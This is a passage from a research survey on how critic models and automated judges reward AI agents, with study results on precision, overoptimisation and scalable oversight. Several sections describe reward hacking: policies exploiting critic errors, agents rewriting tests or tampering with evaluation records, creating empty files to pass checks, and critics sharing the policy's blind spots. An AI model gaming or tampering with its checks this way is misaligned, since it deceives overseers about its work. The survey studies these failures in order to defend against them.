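Developers of software agents can often use a script instead of a critic to check the final answer or the state of the website. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with expert labels, using 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five sets of web tasks, including shopping, forums and office software. Six experts labelled the trajectories. Where two experts reviewed the same trajectory, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

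One study tested 12 judges, meaning critics that give a verdict on a whole attempt. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that were accepted. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one accepted had failed. The most precise judge used GPT-4o and had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The benchmarks' own rules had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall.

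For every 100 real successes, the rules would accept 56, along with 11 failures. The GPT-4o judge would accept 83, along with 36 failures.

The rules miss successes because they often require one exact answer. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so it rejected the answer.

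The judges' mistakes mostly resemble the agreement bias found in later studies. One agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Judges without screenshots could also accept an agent's wrong description of the page, for example when an agent opened the second product in the first row and claimed that the product was in the second row.

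Both kinds of error can change which agent appears better. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of the agents.

| Tasks | Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9 | 47.8 | 17.4 |
| VisualWebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7 | 34.8 | 17.4 |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
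| WorkArena++ | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8 | 14.9 | 11.5 |

The experts found GPT-4o better on all three sets. Under the rules, Qwen was better on two and tied with GPT-4o on the third. The judge also rated Qwen better on two, though by small margins.

Lù and colleagues argue that precision matters most for training because a policy would learn from every failed attempt that a judge marks as a success. They did not train an agent to test this, and their judges are from 2025 or earlier.

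### Phone agents: four rewards, four policies

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, trained agents using judges whose accuracy they had measured. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, has 931 trajectories from four agents on Android phones, covering 68 apps. Two to four people labelled each trajectory. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. About 53% of the trajectories succeeded.

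The study paired five models with six ways of presenting an agent's attempt, giving 30 judges with accuracies from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash using the study's own simple method, which shows the model the agent's actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. More elaborate methods did not do consistently better. One of them, which splits the task into necessary steps and checks each one, was between 78% and 84% accurate.

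In the training experiment, Wang and colleagues took rewards from three models using the simple method and from AndroidWorld's own rule-based check. They used each of these four sources to train the same starting policy, UI-TARS-7B, with the same settings. The training algorithm was GRPO, which here compared groups of attempts at the same task. They then used the rule-based check to measure how often each trained policy succeeded. Accuracy in the table is agreement with human labels on AndroidWorld tasks, and all figures are in per cent.

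| Source of reward | Accuracy | Success on easy tasks, best saved policy | Success on all 116 tasks, best saved policy | Success on all 116 tasks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 94.6 | 54.6 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 39.9 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

More accurate rewards led to better policies, but a larger gap in accuracy did not mean a larger gap in performance. On the benchmark's 205 AndroidWorld trajectories, the rule-based check judged about five more correctly than GPT-5-mini did, and the policy trained on its rewards had a success rate 9.2 percentage points higher on the easy tasks. GPT-5-mini judged about seven more trajectories correctly than GPT-5.2, but the policy trained on its rewards was only 2.8 points better.

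The rule-based check has an unfair advantage because it both trained the policy and graded it. If the check wrongly accepts a shortcut, a policy that learns the shortcut also gets credit for it in the final test. Wang and colleagues therefore treat this result as an upper bound. Excluding it leaves three judges, which is few for establishing a trend. The computing time they report also suggests that they ran training only once per reward. Their three random seeds vary the test tasks, so they don't show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

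#### Two judges with the same accuracy

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as critics, at 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%. About 6% of the attempts GPT-5.2 rewarded were therefore failures, compared with about 20% for Qwen. The policy trained with GPT-5.2 had a success rate 2.7 percentage points higher on the easy tasks than the one trained with Qwen. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that false positives do more damage than false negatives.

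Wang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive because it depends on which copy of each policy they test. They saved a copy of each policy every 50 steps and reported the best one. When training ended at 300 steps, the two policies had the same success rate on the full set of tasks. Reporting the best copy also favours whichever policy's success rate happened to fluctuate higher. The difference is small, since 42.6% and 39.9% correspond to 78 and 73 successes in 183 attempts.

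#### Opposite kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues also ran five judging methods with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen. For each model, they counted an attempt as a hard failure if at least four of the five methods misjudged it.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard failures | 48 | 78 |
| Real successes that it rejected | 30 | 7 |
| Failed attempts that it accepted | 18 | 71 |
| Most common causes | Relying on the last screenshot (12); not recognising an unfamiliar sign of success (9) | Ignoring a condition in the task (27); accepting partial completion (27) |

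GPT-5-mini often rejected an attempt because the evidence of success appeared midway and was no longer visible in the last screenshot. Qwen tended to accept attempts that missed part of the instruction, such as finding a parking lot when the user had asked for the nearest one. Both models sometimes accepted a screen that merely looked right. Only 22 attempts were hard failures for both.

The two profiles could affect a policy differently. A policy trained with GPT-5-mini might learn to finish on a screen that shows the result, which does no harm, while one trained with Qwen could learn to ignore the word "nearest".

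### When a critic trains a better agent than the rules

In the phone experiment, no judge matched the rule-based check. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for agents that use desktop software. Its critic, also called SeekJudge, turns an attempt into a written timeline, then looks up single screenshots when it needs more evidence, instead of reading all of them at once. It scores the whole attempt and classifies each step, and the system combines the score and classifications into one graded reward.

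They trained agents from two starting models in three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. They compared SeekJudge with OSWorld's rules and two other critics. The table gives the average success rate (%) across the three parts on tasks held out from training, measured by OSWorld's rules.

| Source of reward | Starting from UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Starting from Qwen3-VL-8B |
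|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

SeekJudge led the rules by an average of 3.3 points (standard error 1.15), so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Most of it came from one starting model.

On the tasks used for training, the order was reversed. Starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, training with the rules gave a success rate of 56.2%, and training with SeekJudge gave 48.9%. Each part had only 12 to 24 tasks, so a policy could learn to satisfy those particular rules without learning much that applied to new tasks. This may also explain part of the difference from the phone experiment, because 38 of the 61 easy phone tasks had also appeared in training with different details. It can't explain all of the difference, because the rule-based check also did better on the full set of 116 phone tasks,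 most of which were new.

SeekJudge also did best on Wan and colleagues' own offline test. Among critics with 8 or 9 billion parameters, its F1 score was 74.2, compared with 66.7 for CUAJudge and 59.8 for OS-Themis. Its precision was lower than CUAJudge's (68.6% against 72.0%), but its recall was much higher (80.8% against 62.1%). These results don't fit a simple rule that the most precise critic trains the best policy. One possible reason is the graded reward, which can give different scores to two failures that a success-or-failure verdict would treat alike.

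### Testing on the attempts that the policy makes

A good benchmark score can be misleading when choosing a reward model to train a language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a general public benchmark, and on questions from the data used to train the policy. Accuracy on the training questions was a much better predictor of which reward model would train the best policy. Accuracy on RewardBench2 correlated negatively with the trained policy's performance, so picking the model with the highest public score often meant picking a worse one for training.

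A critic can also be accurate on fixed examples but fail to distinguish between a policy's answers to the same question. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a case with science questions, where a judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of answers. But in eight groups of four answers inspected late in training, it gave nearly the same reward to every answer within a group. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so these rewards provided little guidance. A judge of the same type with 1.7 billion parameters kept more of the differences and trained the best policy in the comparison.

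Robot CriticGPT had the same difficulty with close pairs. A fixed test usually mixes good and bad attempts from many sources, while a policy produces several similar attempts at once. A developer can easily check for the problem by scoring a few groups of attempts from the current policy and looking at the spread of scores within each group. If the scores hardly vary although people can see clear differences, the policy will learn little from the critic, however accurate the critic is on the fixed test.

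### Ranking agents and training them

Wang and colleagues also tested how well their 30 judges rank agents. They calculated the success rate of 24 combinations of agent and task set, once from human labels and once from each judge's labels. They checked which measure of a judge's quality predicted whether it put the 24 combinations in the right order. F1 was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.90, followed by accuracy at 0.89. Precision had a correlation of 0.00.

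Some algebra shows why precision matters so little here. If *s* is again the agent's true success rate, and *a* and *f* are the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts, the success rate according to the judge is

*a* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*) = *f* + (*a* − *f*) × *s*

If *a* and *f* are the same for every agent and *a* is greater than *f*, the measured success rate rises with *s*, so the agents are ranked correctly. For example, a lenient judge with *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.25 gives agents with true success rates of 30% and 50% measured rates of 46% and 60%. Both are too high, but the better agent still ranks higher. Judging multiplies the true gap between agents by *a* − *f*, so a larger *a* − *f* makes the gap easier to detect with a limited number of attempts. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, where balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes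 and failures judged correctly.

A judge can rank agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. One judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 91.1% precision, but its ranking of the agents had a correlation of only 0.69 with the human ranking. A lenient judge built on Qwen had 73.3% precision and a ranking correlation of 0.92, although its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 17 points on average. Both had an *a* − *f* of about 0.6, so the Claude judge's error rates must have been higher for some agents than for others. A developer who wants to rank agents should therefore check the judge's error rates for each agent separately.

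A critic's errors are rarely spread evenly. If they were, the same formula suggests that they would only weaken the reward in training. Ranking an agent doesn't change it, but training makes a policy produce more of the failures that the critic accepts, which raises *f* on the policy's attempts. In the extreme, this becomes reward hacking.

Wrongly rejected successes usually do less harm than wrongly accepted failures, but they still slow learning. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts and GRPO compares eight attempts per task. If the critic recognises 95% of the successes, about 55% of the groups contain a correctly rewarded success. If it recognises only 60%, the share falls to about 39%. A strict critic is therefore better suited to a policy that already succeeds fairly often, or to a simulator where extra attempts are easy to run. Early training on a real robot may need a more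 lenient critic, with a person checking some of the attempts it accepts.

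## What happens when an agent learns to exploit the critic

A critic can do well on a fixed test and still fail in training, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the critic overrates. This is called reward hacking, where the policy gets high reward by exploiting the critic's errors instead of doing the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an early case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

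### The arithmetic of false positives

A critic's acceptances are less reliable when the policy rarely succeeds. If a critic accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, 90% of its acceptances are correct when half the attempts succeed. When 5% succeed, 1,000 attempts give 45 correct acceptances and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% are correct. For 90% of acceptances to be correct at that success rate, the critic could accept only about one failure in 190.

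Whether this ruins early training depends on which failures the critic accepts. Suppose the policy learns in each round to reproduce exactly the mix of attempts that the critic accepted in the previous round. The table compares the policy's success rate under two critics that accept 90% of successes and, initially, 10% of failures.

| Failures that the critic accepts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
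|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% |
| One kind of near miss, which makes up 10% of failures at the start | 5% | 32% | 30% | 28% |

With random errors, a success is nine times as likely to pass as a failure, so the odds of success grow ninefold every round. With the near miss, the first round removes every other kind of failure. The critic always accepts the remaining failures, while it still rejects a tenth of the successes.

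Real training moves in smaller steps, but it also favours whatever is already common. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rule for two answers to the same question that earn equal rewards. Under basic policy-gradient training, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

where π₁ and π₂ are the two probabilities and V is the chance that the policy earns the reward at all. The more probable answer pulls ahead. In the example, the near miss starts at 9.5% of attempts and success at 5%, so the near miss would gain on success even if the critic accepted both every time. The factor 1 − V is largest early in training, when few attempts earn anything.

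### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimised before further optimisation does harm. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores as optimisation progressed.

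They measured the amount of optimisation as a distance *d* from the starting policy, where *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the natural logarithm of the factor by which training changed an answer's probability, averaged over the trained policy's answers. If training made every answer that the policy now gives 20 times as probable, the divergence would be ln 20, or about 3, and *d* would be about 1.7.

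For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The formula for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, was

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.5 when *d* is 7.4, and all the gains are gone when *d* reaches 20. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell where the peak was. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

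Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random noise doesn't explain the decline, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each additional point of proxy score would still add a fixed fraction of a point of gold score (half a point if the noise varied as much as the gold score).

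Larger proxies had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation. Policy size mattered less, since the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

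*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Leaving out the reward model, as PLARE does for robots, therefore does not by itself prevent overoptimization. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem either, and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out, they identified no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of labels.

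The 2022 experiments also treat the gold labels as correct by definition, so their curves don't include labelling mistakes. When a critic supplies the labels, its mistakes add to the reward model's.

### A policy that never assembled the nut

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Meta-World arm on a nut-assembly task, using Qwen3-VL as a critic that watched each attempt and judged whether the robot had completed the instruction. Over five runs, the critic's rewards rose, but the arm never completed the task. In examples of this critic's errors, it labelled attempts successful when the robot had only picked up the object.

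Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the critic's weights alone and rewrites its instruction before policy training begins.

1. A person records 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and marks when each one is complete. Software cuts every demonstration into clips that end at each successive time step, so most clips show an unfinished task.
2. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the current instruction and examples of the critic's mistakes. It proposes a new instruction.
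3. The critic judges the clips again. The software keeps the new instruction if it improves the share of unfinished clips rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips accepted.
4. The search repeats this for 100 steps.

With that weight of 0.01, rejecting one more percentage point of the unfinished clips raises the score as much as accepting all the finished ones instead of none. An instruction that makes the critic reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that reaches such an instruction rarely recovers. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran several searches, using different models to propose the instructions, and kept the best result.

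On a can pick-and-place task, the critic at first accepted every finished clip and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. If the original rates held for whole attempts and a policy succeeded 5% of the time, only 17% of the attempts the critic accepted would be successes. But both sets of rates come from the clips that guided the search, and the failures among them all show successful attempts before they were finished. The rates therefore don't show how the critic would judge an attempt in which the robot dropped the can in the wrong place.

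The trained policies are better evidence. On four Meta-World tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%, and on one task the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Policies trained with RoboReward almost never succeeded on these simulated tasks, although RoboReward had trained a real WidowX arm fairly well. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate, averaged over three runs, was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with the true reward.

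Some of the new instructions are odd. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because it looks red to the critic when the gripper is beside it. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction fitted this closely to one camera view could stop working if the view changed. The instruction also stays fixed during training, so nothing corrects it if the policy finds a new way to exploit the critic.

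### False rewards against missed successes

Demo2Reward gives up nearly a third of the finished clips to eliminate the false positives. That makes sense if false positives do more damage than false negatives, as Huang and colleagues found. They compared two faulty versions of an otherwise perfect critic for simulated games. One failed to reward a certain share of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at places covering the same share of the map.

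The comparison is a little uneven, since 10% of a map contains many more places than 10% of a list of subgoals. The games also require long sequences of correct steps before the agent receives the true reward, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In an easier task, rewarding a half-correct attempt might help the agent explore.

The real critics in the study compared the agent's behaviour with a written instruction by cosine similarity. They gave high scores when the recording was reversed, when "do not" was added to the instruction, and when the agent completed only half of a two-part instruction. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key and leave the room, the agent earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

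Their fix, called BiMI, gives at most one reward per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold set on known successes. The reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the critic marked that instruction as fulfilled. If the critic marked climbing a ladder as fulfilled at 30% of time steps, the reward for the ladder falls to 0.7. The table gives game scores for one of the two critics. Scores are comparable only within a column, and every agent also received the game's own reward.

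| Additional reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Critic | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Critic with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Critic and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Critic with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Without BiMI, the agent did worse with the critic than with no critic in all three games. BiMI helped in two of them, especially when combined with a bonus for reaching new situations, which gave the agent something to learn from between the rarer rewards. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the agent still did far better without the critic, so reducing false positives is not always enough to make a critic useful.

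### Changing the reward and watching for hacks

The critics in those games were small models that compared embeddings. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied larger vision-language models as the policies being trained. Each model was given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers used three simple rewards. The first checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for key words from a reference answer, and the third added a key-word check for visual evidence. A much larger model that was not involved in the training judged whether each answer was a hack, such as a needless refusal or an invented detail. The table gives the percentage of hacks on clear-cut questions, by the size of the trained model in billions of weights.

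| Reward | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With reference answer and visual evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, but with the form-only reward, even the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. Ambiguous questions raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1%.

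The visual check increased hacking at every size, presumably because a model can mention objects without using them to reach its answer. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model check the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether a check helps depends on how reliable it is. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the checker.

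Yao and colleagues tested whether training creates hacks or only keeps old ones by looking at the answers that earned more reward than the model had earned before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacks were more common among these answers than overall, so the extra reward went disproportionately to hacks. Comparing hacking rates before and after training would show more directly how many hacks were new. A developer can run the same check with little effort by having people review a sample of the attempts whose rewards have risen most.

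The training algorithm also mattered. In a stress test that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else, GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53%. The rate was 67% to 68% for RLOO, a related algorithm that does not rescale rewards by their spread within the group. GRPO was also the slowest to raise its reward, so it may seem more resistant partly because it had optimised less.

### Errors that many tasks share

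Researchers disagree about how much verifier error training can tolerate, as Li and colleagues describe. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that up to 20% noise in the verifier changed validation reward by no more than one point. Rad and colleagues (2026) argue that noise affects how long training takes but not its final result, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning amplified hacks that a trace of contaminated data had introduced.

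Li and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how many tasks share the same error. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. This kept the false-positive rate constant while they varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from none to all 64.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to an average of 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the average rose to 16%, and accuracy reached only 84%. The ten runs with the shared error ended between 2% and 56%. At three times the learning rate, the shared error grew strongly in all ten runs, while the separate errors still shrank.

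The number of problems sharing an error matters because the network uses one set of weights for all of them. Accepting the wrong answer "37" on one problem makes the network more likely to give it on every problem, and rejecting it on another has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

In a simplified version of their theory, the shared weights push a wrong answer up when

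*u* > V

where *u* is the share of problems that accept it, weighted mainly by how likely the policy is to give it on each problem, and V is the average chance of earning the reward. If half the problems accept an answer, training pushes it up while the policy earns rewards 30% of the time and down once it earns them 70% of the time. Early training is thus the dangerous period for shared errors as well. The rule gives only a direction, and Li and colleagues found other effects of similar size that it leaves out.

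Both views can therefore be right about different errors. If a hidden button fools the critic on one task, training on many others may suppress the behaviour. But if the critic accepts any agent's claim to have finished, it makes the same mistake on every task, and training is much more likely to amplify it. This application to agents extrapolates from a network with about 100,000 weights, whose errors the researchers had planted. They offer their explanation of the conflicting studies as a hypothesis.

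A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests repairing errors shared by all problems before scattered ones. Removing one shared error gave an accuracy 8 points higher than removing the same number of scattered errors at the usual learning rate, and 38 points higher at the faster one. Counting errors alone would not have distinguished the two repairs.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Fresh labels

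Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens if developers stop several times to train a new reward model on the policy's current behaviour. Dividing a distance *d* into *k* equal stages adds

β*d* ln *k*

to the gold score. In the earlier example, the gains were gone at a distance of 20. Four stages would bring the score there to about 5.6, almost four times the original peak. That is surely too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model brings the same early gains as the first. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

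This requires new labels at every stage. In their experiments, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and training on the same comparisons four times was no substitute for collecting more. An outdated reward model may have caused robot CriticGPT's plateau. New labels from the same critic can fix that problem, but some labels have to come from people or sensors to correct for flaws the critic can't detect.

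#### Stricter acceptance

A stricter critic needs no new labels during training, but the policy receives rewards less often. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time and the critic accepts 68.8% of successes, as on the can task, a correct reward comes on average every 29 attempts instead of every 20. On a real arm, each correct reward then takes about 45% more robot time. A higher threshold, such as the 0.8 in VLAW, still lets through failures that the critic accepts with full confidence.

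#### Judges that query the environment

With software agents, another remedy is to have the judge look for evidence that the agent's screenshots don't contain. In *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a general model writes a short checking task after a phone agent has finished. If the agent was told to take two photos, for example, the check is to find the newest photos in the gallery. A second agent carries out the check on the phone, and the general model compares what the two agents found.

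Checking whether a task was completed is usually easier than completing it. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the checks in an average of 6.2 steps, but only 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps. ProRe's verdicts were 93.7% accurate on average across three agents, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only observed. The next table shows the effect of adding each part of the system, as percentages of all attempts in one test.

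| Version | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking in the app | 7.7 | 3.4 | 88.8 |
| Checking with a generic question | 2.6 | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| Checking task written for the case | 1.7 | 6.9 | 91.4 |
| Also comparing written claims | 3.4 | 3.4 | 93.1 |
| Also repeating the check | 2.6 | 2.6 | 94.8 |

Comparing claims produced the most accurate version but doubled the share of false positives (accepted failures), from 1.7% to 3.4%. In a test of this size, that is probably a difference of two attempts.

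Judging an attempt costs 6.3 cents with ProRe, against 1.0 to 1.7 cents with the passive judges. But Dai and colleagues estimate that collecting 1,000 correctly recognised successes would cost roughly $1,750 with either kind of judge, because each attempt by the agent itself costs around 92 cents. The judge's price would matter more if the agent were cheaper. They did not train a policy on ProRe's verdicts, leaving that to future work.

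Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) did train one in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. Their judge, VAGEN, begins with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it chooses earlier screenshots to open. It runs commands on the computer or operates the programs itself only after that. The table compares VAGEN with other judges on desktop tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B had attempted, using people's verdicts as ground truth. Every judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

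| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 76.6% | 79.4% |
| ProRe | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| VAGEN | 88.5% | 90.1% |

VAGEN also averaged 15 steps to ProRe's 25, because it often found enough evidence in the recording. Cui and colleagues then trained UI-TARS with GRPO on about 6,000 generated tasks. UI-TARS's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's rewards, 3.8 points higher than with ProRe's. The improvement over the starting policy is clear, but the lead over ProRe is about 14 of 361 tasks and could be due to chance.

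Even this judge's rewards would be unreliable for an agent that rarely succeeds. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that it accepted about 5% of the failures. If that rate held for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, about half of the attempts the judge accepted would be failures. Starting with easier tasks, or with a policy already trained on demonstrations, would raise the success rate and make the same judge's rewards more reliable.

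Querying also requires the environment to be as the agent left it, and the judge must not change it before seeing the evidence. A robot critic has fewer options, though it could request another camera view or have the arm tug on a lid. Agents can also manipulate the evidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite tests or tamper with the records used to judge them. If a judge checks only that a file with the right name exists, a policy could learn to create an empty one.

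## Whether a critic can supervise systems as capable as itself

A judge that queries the environment still has to know what to look for and recognise a fault. This gets harder as policies improve. Many critics are now only about as capable as the policies they judge, and OpenAI's code reviewer runs on the same model that writes the code. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, and critic models are one candidate if people can trust them.

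### Checking compared with doing

The main argument for relying on critics is that checking work often takes less skill than producing it. Finding a false step in a proof, for example, should take less searching than inventing the proof.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this by having three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had solved correctly. The models therefore did better than approving every step, which would have made the two shares equal. But the result doesn't show how much easier checking is than solving, because random guessing would also usually beat the share solved correctly when most steps were wrong.

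A more useful measure is how much accuracy rises when only the answers a checker accepts are kept. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The study covered 37 models on nine sets of tasks. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. They were also larger for mathematics and logic than for factual questions.

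Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while writing it. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The policy may therefore get much of the benefit of checking before the critic receives the answer, leaving less for the critic to add.

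#### Do critics improve along with the models they judge?

More capable judges tend to be less erratic. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of pairs of answers when their order was swapped, while the strongest judges tested did so on 12% to 15%.

But getting better at a task does not reliably make a model better at judging it. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write proofs in advanced mathematics and judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had marked. The table gives percentages for six of the eleven models.

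| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2 | 38.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover, yet it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, about as many as the weakest prover did. On 31 harder problems that appeared in both tests, better provers were usually better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to reject more valid ones, so proving ability hardly predicted the combined score (a correlation of 0.21). GPT-5.5 rejected most of those valid proofs over small omissions or choices of notation.

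These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better on both tests. The ability to reject bad work, which matters most in training, mostly rose with proving ability. But problems can still be too hard for any available checker. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on difficult problems, checking performance plateaued however capable the checker was.

Critics can also use tools and more time. Trębacz and colleagues found that their code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code. But limiting the reviewer's computation hurt its performance more on model-written code, which a training critic has to judge, than on human-written code.

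### Mistakes that critic and policy share

If a critic and a policy hold the same false belief, the policy's wrong answer will look right to the critic. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how common this is. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy, because two good models will agree on most questions anyway. Theirs is

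κ = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

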